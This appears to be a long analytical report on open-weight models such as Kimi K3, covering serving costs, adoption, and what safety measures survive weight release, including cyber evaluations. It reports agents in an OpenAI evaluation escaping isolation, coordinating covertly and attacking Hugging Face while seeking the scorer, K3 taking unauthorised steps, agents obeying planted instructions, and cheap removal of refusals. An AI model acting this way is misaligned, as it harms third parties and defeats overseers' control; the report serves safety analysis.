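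2.72 × 10¹² × 4.25/8 + 55 × 10⁹ × 2 ≈ 1.56 × 10¹² bytes

K3.1 Pro is the same size. Its weights would take up about 5.6 terabytes if they were all stored at 16 bits, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

The weights have to fit in the memory of the AI chips, with room left for each user's attention cache. Dell's copy of the Kimi K3 model card lists a server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible. Eight of those chips together have about 2.3 terabytes of memory. Loading K3 leaves roughly 0.7 terabytes free, enough for about 25 sessions that each fill the million-token context window. Moonshot still recommends linking 64 or more chips.

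The reason is mostly the cost per token. To write a token, the chips must read all its active weights from memory, which for K3 is about 136 gigabytes. If they write one token for each of 100 users at the same time, those tokens go to different experts. With random and even routing, they would use this share of the experts in each layer:

1 − (1 − 16/896)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 84%

The chips then read about 1.3 terabytes to produce 100 tokens, or 13 gigabytes per token. With 1,000 users, nearly every expert is in use, and the chips read only about 1.6 gigabytes per token. These figures exclude the users' caches, which can't be shared. A large cluster with thousands of customers can therefore generate tokens far more cheaply than a company that runs K3 for a few dozen engineers.

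More people can run smaller models. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, runs on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The examples on Mistral Large 4's model card use eight chips. The newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* mentions developers who ran even K3 on clusters of consumer graphics cards, though running a model for one person is much easier than serving a whole company.

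Most users of the largest models will therefore rent them, and the company they rent from can see what they do. Requests to Moonshot's own service go to Moonshot. An American host can log its customers' requests, filter them or close accounts, and the requests need not reach Moonshot. Nobody outside can watch customers who run the model on their own machines. The K3 licence requires users to obey the law but doesn't list forbidden uses or oblige hosts to monitor anyone. Moonshot could add such duties to its agreements with large hosts, and a government that wanted to regulate the use of K3 could reach those hosts much more easily than people with their own copies.

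### What a long session costs

Hosts usually charge different prices for new input, cached input and output. K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens of new input and $10 per million tokens of output, a third less than K3. With K3, Moonshot charged a tenth of the new input price for cached input. At the same discount, cached input for K3.1 Pro costs $0.20 per million tokens.

An agent's bill can include far more tokens than fit in the context window, because the harness resends the earlier text at every turn. In a 500-turn job where the harness occasionally condenses the text, each turn might average 200,000 cached tokens, 4,000 new tokens and 2,000 output tokens. The job would then use 100 million cached tokens, 2 million new tokens and 1 million output tokens. The table compares K3.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5.1, which costs $10 for input and $50 for output according to Inc. Russia. It assumes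 that Anthropic also charges a tenth of the input price for cached text.

| Part of the bill | Tokens | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 100 million | $20 | $100 |
| New input | 2 million | $4 | $20 |
| Output | 1 million | $10 | $50 |
| Total | 103 million | $34 | $170 |

More than half of each bill is for text the model has already processed. If the cache held only 90% of the input, the K3.1 Pro session would cost about $49, and with no cache it would cost $214. So a host with a lower list price but a worse cache can easily cost more.

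Renting a private cluster of 64 chips at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost about $138,000 a month, enough to buy roughly 4,000 of these $34 sessions from Moonshot. A company with fewer long jobs than that each month would need another reason to run its own cluster, such as keeping its data private.

The table assumes the same number of tokens for both models, but in practice they use different amounts. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* compares list prices with the cost of running every test in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Kimi K3's list prices were 70% below those of Claude Fable 5, but the tests cost only 57% less, at $2,437 compared with $5,631. If both models used input and output in similar proportions, K3 must have used about 44% more tokens. K3's output price was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the tests cost only 29% less. Running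 the tests on GLM-5.2 cost $712, far less than on any of the other three models.

A cheap attempt is also no bargain if it fails. If failures are independent and a person checks each attempt, the expected cost of one success is:

(cost of attempt + cost of checking) / success rate

In Moonshot's October table, K3.1 Pro scores 31.5% on ProgramBench and Fable 5.1 scores 53.5%. If an attempt costs $34 with K3.1 Pro and $170 with Fable 5.1, and checking is free, the average cost per success is $108 and $318 respectively. K3.1 Pro would remain cheaper unless its token use almost tripled. But if checking an attempt costs more than about $160, which could be two hours of an engineer's time, Fable 5.1 becomes cheaper. On SWE-Marathon, K3.1 Pro scores higher, 51.7% to 45.6%, so including the cost of checking increases its advantage.

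In the same comparison, K3 wrote about 33 tokens per second, less than half Fable 5's speed, so it would take more than eight hours to write the million output tokens in the example. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro with a "Highspeed" version that writes two to three times as fast as the standard one.

### Why companies give weights away

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and so few people adopted it that the company released the later ones with open weights, according to Interconnected. Programmers in the United States, most of whom had never heard of Moonshot, then found the models good and cheap for coding. Open weights also let Moonshot reach customers it couldn't serve itself, since it is short of chips and some companies refuse to send data to a Chinese firm. But American hosts kept all the money they earned from Kimi. Moonshot is using the K3 licence to try to collect some of that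 money without affecting most users.

Other companies publish weights because they make their money elsewhere. Cheap models increase demand for Nvidia's chips and Amazon's servers, whoever trained the models. Xiaomi sells phones and Alibaba sells cloud computing. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* finds a pattern in share prices that fits this explanation. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, around the launch of K3, Z.ai's shares fell 35% and MiniMax's fell 17%, while Alibaba's fell less than 1% and Xiaomi's rose 4%. Chip stocks were falling for other reasons that week, so the launch may not have caused all of the losses, but a general fall wouldn't explain why Z.ai and MiniMax, which depend on selling models, did so much worse than Alibaba and Xiaomi.

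Meta has income from advertising, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also gives a political reason for openness. He argues that a few companies shouldn't control advanced AI, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay alongside Muse Glimmer and complained of American restrictions that benefit foreign laboratories. Constellation Research gives a more commercial explanation, saying that the cost of running AI has surged and businesses want control of their models. Meta's licence stops large cloud companies from selling Muse Spark Open without a deal, which suggests that Meta has commercial aims too.

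Some critics see the Chinese releases as an attempt to undercut American companies. When Moonshot launched K2 in July 2025 at $0.60 for input and $2.50 for output, the analyst David Nicholson told TechTarget that selling below cost to dominate a market is called dumping. The charge is hard to assess because Moonshot's costs are private. It is less plausible for running the models than for training them, because an American host that sells GLM-5.2 has to cover its own chips and electricity from the price it charges. But the host doesn't have to recover what Z.ai spent on training, whereas Anthropic has to fund Claude's training from what its customers pay.

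If anyone could host Claude, competition would push its price down towards the cost of renting chips. This is the main commercial reason why Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models closed. On the marketplace OpenRouter, from May to September 2025, customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, and still sent about 80% of their tokens to closed models. They were paying partly for better models and partly for reliability, support, and a supplier they could hold to a contract. The closed labs also argue that publishing the weights removes their safeguards. Publication would also give competitors everything they now try to learn from Claude's answers.

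OpenAI and Google publish smaller open-weight models, gpt-oss and Gemma respectively. These attract developers who want to run models on their own hardware, and they compete with small Chinese models without threatening their makers' flagships. Nvidia is more open with its Nemotron models and publishes the training data and recipes for some of them, which makes sense because it profits when more people train models.

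### Who uses the models

Downloads are the most common measure of adoption. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over a year, a larger share than any other country's, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The article also repeats a count of more than 10 billion downloads in total. That is more than one for every person on Earth, so machines must account for most of them. A testing system may download the same small model every time it starts, while a host can download K3 once and serve it to thousands of customers. Downloads are therefore a poor measure of use and probably exaggerate the importance of small models.

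Another measure is the number of modified versions that people upload. In March 2026, Alibaba's models had more of these than Google's and Meta's combined. These uploads are better evidence that developers build on the models, since someone had to make each version, but one enthusiast can upload dozens that nobody uses.

The share of hosted tokens comes closer to measuring use. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* estimates weekly traffic on OpenRouter and separates the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI from all other models.

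| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models of the four US labs, trillion tokens | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four laboratories lost most of their share of OpenRouter's traffic in six months, even though their traffic nearly tripled, because traffic to all other models grew almost sixteenfold. Those other models include American open ones, so the remaining 77% isn't all Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they chose a service that makes it easy to switch models, while many large companies buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. At average 2025 prices, if all other models were priced as open ones, the four laboratories' 23% of tokens would still bring in about 70% of the revenue.

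As worded, the range of 30% to 46% in The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* is American businesses' share of companies' token use on Chinese open-weight models. It is easy to mistake for those models' share of American businesses' token use, which would be a much stronger claim.

The chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase says the company halved its AI spending after switching to Kimi and GLM, and the delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi some of its simpler tasks, according to Inc. Russia. The American startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Governments also use Chinese weights. Singapore's national AI programme built its latest regional model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Malaysia announced in 2025 that its national AI system would run on DeepSeek.

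These examples can't show how common the practice is. Coinbase had a saving to announce, but a company that expects criticism for using a Chinese model has good reason not to disclose it, especially now that Congress is examining the use of such models at Airbnb and the coding company Cursor. The licences seldom require disclosure. The MIT licence requires a company to keep the copyright notice when it distributes the model itself, but not when it only sells a service that uses the model, and Moonshot's display rule applies only to very large products.

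## Safety once the weights are public

A company that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines chooses which safety measures to use with it. The developer of a closed model makes that choice itself, and usually combines several measures because each sometimes fails. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests and filters what users send and receive, usually with separate, smaller models. It also watches for patterns of misuse and closes the accounts involved. If a fault turns up after launch, the developer can correct or withdraw the model.

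### Which safeguards survive

Once the weights are public, most of these measures depend on whoever runs the copy.

| Safeguard | Developer's own service | Hosting company | User's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Work, though some prompts get round them | Work unless the host retrains the model | Work until the user trains them away |
| Filters | Developer runs them | Host's choice | User's choice |
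| Monitoring | Developer can see all use | Host can see its own customers | Nobody outside can see anything |
| Account bans | Work until the user gets another account | Banned users can try another host | None |
| Correction | Reaches every user at once | Host's choice | User's choice |
| Withdrawal | Possible | One host can stop while others continue | Impossible |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Works | Works | Works until the user puts it back |

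A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can trivially disable them (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Customers of a closed service can't disable its filters, even when one interrupts ordinary programming, as Claude Fable 5's did on SWE-Marathon.

Renting an open-weight model doesn't guarantee a filter either. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 on Moonshot's own service, where a filter was active, and at another host that ran the official weights without one. K3's reasoning was on in the first test and off in the second, so a difference between the results wouldn't show the effect of the filter alone.

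Safety test results mean different things for open and closed models. When UK AISI and CAISI compared K3's cyber capabilities with those of American closed models, they switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Anyone who downloads K3 can use all the capabilities the institutes measured, while the public gets the closed models with those safeguards on.

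Of the controls a developer loses by releasing a model's weights, the ability to withdraw the model is the hardest to replace. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month by Casper and colleagues' count. Britain's AISI describes the growing cyber capabilities of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

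This matters most for users who want to bypass the safeguards. A hospital that runs K3 on its own servers, by contrast, has good reason to keep the model's refusals and add a filter.

### The price of removing refusals

Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds to certain requests and leaves its knowledge of the subject in place, so a little more training can bring the answers back. Researchers call the change a "wrapper" around the model's abilities.

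The best estimate of what it costs to remove a large recent model's refusals comes from a safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, quoted in Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* With less than $500 of compute and about ten hours of work, an expert reduced the model's refusals on standard tests of harmful requests from 100% to 5%. The model kept nearly all its abilities. Nexairi is a secondary source, but the result fits earlier research on smaller models.

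The starting figure of 100% means that, by the usual measure, Moonshot had trained K2.5 well to refuse. The expert undid that training for about 0.02% of what Xiaomi spent on its reinforcement learning run for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. K3 has roughly three times as many active parameters as K2.5, so the same amount of training might cost around $1,600 and would need more chips at once. Only one person has to pay this, because the modified weights are as easy to copy as the originals. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

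UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations, so for some requests a user doesn't need to spend money removing them.

Users can also remove safeguards by accident. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested circuit breaking, a method applied after the main training to scramble a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. It was among the most durable methods available, yet it quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could disable the safeguards in the same way without noticing.

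### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, of the non-profit EleutherAI and the British institute, tested the idea that a model can't provide information it never learned. Their concern was biology that could help someone make a biological weapon, and they used related but harmless knowledge as a stand-in.

*Deep Ignorance* trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on all the text. For the others, a program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. A strong filter removed every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. A weaker version used a small classifier in the final phase to tell dangerous documents from ordinary biology, and removed about 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used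 for training.

To measure what the models knew, the researchers started with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the questions right, so the researchers removed those that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version. Their scores on subjects outside biology did not drop.

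The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant science. The filtered models resisted this through 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles had undone circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models unchanged.

Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour. If cost scales with active parameters, attacking a model like K2.5 with the same number of tokens would cost nearly $500, about as much as removing K2.5's refusals. If filtering works as well at that size, spending enough to remove the refusals would not restore the missing biology knowledge. But each attack used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the amount used to train the models, and the experiment doesn't show what 100 times the budget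 would do. A test of factual knowledge also doesn't show whether a model could guide someone through real laboratory work.

The team mixed invented biology into the final phase of training, hoping to confuse the filtered models further, but this didn't help and often raised their test scores. The team suspects that even false biology taught the models enough of the vocabulary to guess better.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) had more success by alternating ordinary training on filtered text with steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. The method reduces accuracy somewhat on the text the model is supposed to learn, though the trade-off improved as models got larger. Medicine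 was again a stand-in, and few developers would want to remove medical knowledge from a real product.

Laboratories already filter training data for models of biological sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins. It also cites work by Rathi and Radford on language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. That is encouraging, but K3 is about 1,500 times as large as the largest of those models. A bigger model may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether such models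 need stricter filtering.

A stricter filter also removes more good text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents, which is a reason to remove individual words or passages rather than whole documents. Some knowledge may still get through. The same paper gives the example of an early language model that could produce basic French, although its training data seemed to contain none.

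Filtering was also ineffective in practice for gpt-oss, according to a study cited by Casper and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Hacking is a difficult case for filtering because attack and defence use the same skills, which overlap with ordinary programming.

### K3.1 Pro and the missing cyber data

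Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro by filtering its training data. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found that cyber-related text and vulnerability research had ended up in the text for mid-training, a phase between pre-training and post-training, and in the tasks for reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept general programming.

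The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and that a similar version without the risk-reduction measures scored 90.5%. Nobody outside the company had verified the scores.

How much the 9.5 points matter depends on the attack. If the steps are independent, an attacker who needs five exploits in a row would succeed 61% of the time with the unfiltered version and 35% with the filtered one. An attacker who needs only one exploit and can try twice would succeed 96% of the time with the filtered version, which is more often than with a single try on the unfiltered one. A second try probably helps less than this, because a model that fails on a hard flaw once is likely to fail on it again.

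K3.1 Pro is also a poor match for the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. O'Brien and colleagues kept the unwanted text out from the start of training, whereas Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. Leaving text out of the later phases can't erase what K3 had already learned, so fine-tuning might recover the lost 9.5 points quite easily. Moonshot could test this by fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on the removed text and publishing how many tokens it takes to get back to 90.5%.

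Even after filtering, K3.1 Pro did better on the test than its predecessor, so its release still increased the hacking ability available in open weights. Moonshot says it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Because this standard is relative, it allows stronger open models as closed ones improve, including models that would have seemed too dangerous to publish a year earlier. It also doesn't account for the safeguards on closed models, which many attackers can't get past.

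### What search can put back

Agents can look things up, which weakens any safeguard that relies on the model lacking knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and gave the models the abstract along with each question. Models trained on filtered data did well. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstracts, every defence failed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a different way to remove knowledge during training and predicts that it will have the same weakness.

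O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the tool without the model. This objection is fair for a single fact in one document, but weaker when the work requires reading and reconciling many documents, which agents do much faster than people. In an astrophysics example from Kimi, K3 cross-checked more than 20 papers, found inconsistencies in published formulas and reproduced a known result in about two hours. Moonshot estimates that an experienced researcher would need one to two weeks.

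Search probably restores facts better than skills. A question becomes trivial if the agent finds an abstract containing the answer, but an agent that finds an article about a software flaw still has to write a working exploit, which models practise during reinforcement learning. An agent with a test machine can also practise during the job, because it can see at once whether an attempt worked. A fair test would give both versions of K3.1 Pro the same reference library and several hours. If the gap shrank from 9.5 points to two, filtering would mostly be slowing down the agent's first attempts.

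The same weakness can be useful in closed models. A developer could train one filtered model for everyone and give it access to a database of sensitive biology only when it is working for an approved laboratory. If the developer published the weights, anyone with a similar database could bypass that control.

### Decisions nobody asked for

Open-weight agents can also do harm when their users mean well. Moonshot says K3 tends to make unexpected decisions, which the company calls "excessive proactiveness" and attributes to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. Such training probably makes guessing more common because, if nobody is available to answer questions during a task, an attempt that stops to ask gets no reward, while one that guesses sometimes succeeds.

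Users often need an agent to go beyond its instructions, though. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something the job turned out to require. The agent could have worked out about half of the useful later requests from the project. In one of the paper's examples, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks the agent to retry failed payments. According to the logs, the shop has usually charged the customer already, so an agent that does exactly as asked will charge people twice.

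Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind and gave the agents either the full requirements or only what a typical user would know. With the partial instructions, the success rates of eight leading models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence worked much better than telling them to follow it literally, but they still did worse than with the full requirements.

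So an agent that never exceeds its instructions would be a worse agent. The useful distinction is between working out what the user needs and taking a step the user hasn't authorised. In the invoice job, correcting the refund code was working out what the user needed, while rewriting the refund test would have been an unauthorised step. Moonshot advises users to write explicit limits into K3's standing instructions. That helps with limits the user thinks of, but users can forget to state a prohibition as easily as a requirement. It is safer for the harness to remove the agent's ability to take such steps, for example by giving it a copy of the customer database instead of the original.

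These measures still work after the weights are published because the person running the model wants them to. However, Moonshot can no longer fix K3's impulsiveness for every user, because people can keep running K3 even if the company trains a less impulsive successor.

### Planted instructions

Someone other than the user can also steer an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or e-mail that the agent will read. In tests by CAISI in September 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 followed malicious instructions of this kind 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on leading American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and gave away login details.

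R1-0528 dates from May 2025, and DeepSeek has replaced it several times since, so the result doesn't show how current Chinese models would behave. The 2026 assessment of K3 by UK AISI and CAISI doesn't show this either, because it covered only cyber capabilities. Long tasks increase the risk for any model. An agent that obeys only 1% of planted instructions has a 39% chance of obeying at least one if it encounters 50 during a task.

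Publishing a model's weights helps both users and attackers. A user who worries about planted instructions can train the model to ignore them or add a filter suited to the job. But an attacker can download the same weights and test different wordings in private until one works. With a closed model, the attacker has to test them on the developer's service, where repeated attempts may attract attention.

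### What developers test and publish

Moonshot's launch post for K3 gives scores on dozens of capability benchmarks and a short list of limitations, but no results from safety tests. Leading closed developers have published more. O'Brien and colleagues quote three examples from 2025:

- Google warned that later revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach a critical level of harmful help to novices.
- Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
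- OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

In these assessments, the companies tested their own products against thresholds they had set. Several developers had mentioned filtering dangerous material from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none explained precisely what it had removed, how, or how well the filtering had worked. Moonshot's comparison of K3.1 Pro with and without filtering is fairly informative by that standard, even though it is a single pair of scores on a private test.

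A 100% refusal rate describes a closed product reasonably well, but anyone can modify an open model after its release. K2.5's refusal rate no longer described the model after someone spent $500 modifying it. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to test what a model can do after tampering, for instance by fine-tuning it on harmful material before they release it.

Timing also matters more, because the developer can't act on anything it learns after publication. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights 11 days after launching the model on its own service. UK AISI and CAISI published their first findings seven days after the launch, when Moonshot could still have held the weights back. Casper and colleagues recommend such staged releases, though 11 days is a short time to find rare failures in a model that works for hours at a time.

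### What outsiders can do with open weights

With open weights, outside researchers can examine a model's internal calculations, alter one part to see what changes, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. If the model is closed, they see only what the service returns, and the developer may change the model during a study. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. The *Deep Ignorance* team published its filtered and unfiltered models, so others can look for weaknesses that the team missed.

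Moonshot released K3's weights along with a technical report, fast attention code, a library for communication between the model's experts and tools for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Researchers can use these to study K3 in conditions close to those Moonshot built it for. But they don't have the training data, so they can't directly check what Moonshot filtered out.

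Outsiders can also fix the faults they find. If K3's impulsiveness turns out to be easy to train away, a university or company can publish a corrected version without waiting for Moonshot. The correction reaches only people who choose to install it. That is enough when a fault annoys users, but anyone who benefits from the fault can keep using the original version.

### The attack on Hugging Face

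Keeping weights private doesn't make an agent safe. The newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported that K3 had been published on Hugging Face, and also included a timeline of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents broke into the site between 11 and 13 July 2026 while taking part in a cyber evaluation inside OpenAI.

METR examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This resembles the reward hacking that appears in training on long tasks, except that the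 agents looked for the scorer on another company's computers.

Most of the safeguards on a closed service had no bearing on this attack. The agents weren't customers, so there were no accounts to ban, and the isolation that should have contained them failed. Monitoring didn't catch the attack in time either. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

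OpenAI's control of the model did matter after that, because it could contain the agents and had records from which METR could reconstruct who had sent what to whom. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning. Moonshot could do the same if K3 misbehaved in Moonshot's sandboxes, since publishing weights doesn't reduce a laboratory's control over its internal experiments. But if a customer's copy of K3 attacked another company from the customer's machines, Moonshot would have no records to examine and no way to stop it. The victim would have to detect the attack, trace it to those machines and get someone there to switch them off.

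## What open models add to cyberattack and defence

A criminal group without Kimi K3 can still buy hacking tools, hire skilled people or try to get round a closed model's safeguards. The marginal risk of publishing a model is the harm that publication makes possible beyond what existing tools and closed models already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

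Suppose 100 groups can already break into a certain kind of company network, and 150 could do so with a newly released open model. The release adds attacks by 50 more groups, minus any attacks that defenders prevent by using the same model. If an equally capable open model would have come out four months later, the release adds only four months of those attacks.

How much risk a new open model appears to add depends heavily on what it is compared with. A developer that compares each new model with the last open one may find every time that it adds little, even though ten such releases together add a lot. Comparing it with closed models can also understate the risk, because a closed model helps attackers only if they get past its filters and account checks.

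Hacking is the easiest case to study because a long attack is an agentic task much like those in programming benchmarks, and a computer can check whether the attack worked.

### Short tasks and a simulated network

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

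AISI gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest suit someone with more than ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. Only eight of the tasks were at the expert level, so the comparison is least certain there.

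AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to carry out a whole attack. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the strongest closed model even at release.

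AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain such a long job.

At the developers' list prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, though extra attempts don't help with a step that the model never gets past. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up to maximise their performance.

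AISI regards the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Defenders can't use GLM-5.2's lag to predict how long the next such period will last, because GLM-5.2 had not matched Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. In April 2026, those two models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

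### Kimi K3's one complete attack

Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average and completed it once in ten attempts. These figures come from the joint assessment that UK AISI and CAISI published on 23 July 2026 and updated on 12 August, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) repeats them. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average within the same token limit. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed the attack six and seven times in ten attempts each.

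With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be from below 1% to about 45%, at 95% confidence. A 100-million-token run on K3 would cost about $50, assuming the same mix of cached, new and output tokens as in the 500-turn job priced earlier. If the success rate is 10%, one completed attack would therefore cost about $500, which is probably less than an expert would charge for 20 hours.

In a real attack, the nine failures could alert defenders, which could hurt the attacker much more than the wasted money. The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately built a route through it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reported in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly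 defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 kept track of long attacks through repeated setbacks, whereas GLM-5.2 often did not get past the early stages. On Irregular's harder set of tasks, K3 made some progress but had no verified successes.

### Why the estimates of the lag differ

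On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the top open model on its index of cyber capabilities, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI had found a lag of four to seven months for an older model, so the new figure could suggest that open models had fallen further behind.

The difference probably has more to do with the tests. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August, so Epoch's estimate puts it at about the level of closed models from January or February. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 had already matched Opus 4.6, a February model, and CAISI reached the same conclusion in its own July tests. GLM-5.3 is clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2, so AISI's short tasks would probably give it a shorter lag than Epoch's index does. The lag AISI found on the simulated network, almost seven months, is much closer to Epoch's.

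Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 point to a shorter lag. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview appeared in April, so the lag would be about four months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that open models are dangerous, so an independent repeat of the test would help.

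### Comparing scores on ExploitBench

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests AI models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns up to 16 flags for reaching successive stages, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. CAISI reports the share of available flags that a model captures.

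A model can therefore get a respectable score without completing any exploits. K3 scored 32% in the joint assessment but did not reach the last stage, arbitrary code execution, on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable closed models reached it on 20 tasks on average.

Moonshot reports 74.7% for K3.1 Pro, in the October table that ITHome reproduces.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Reported by |
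|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 |
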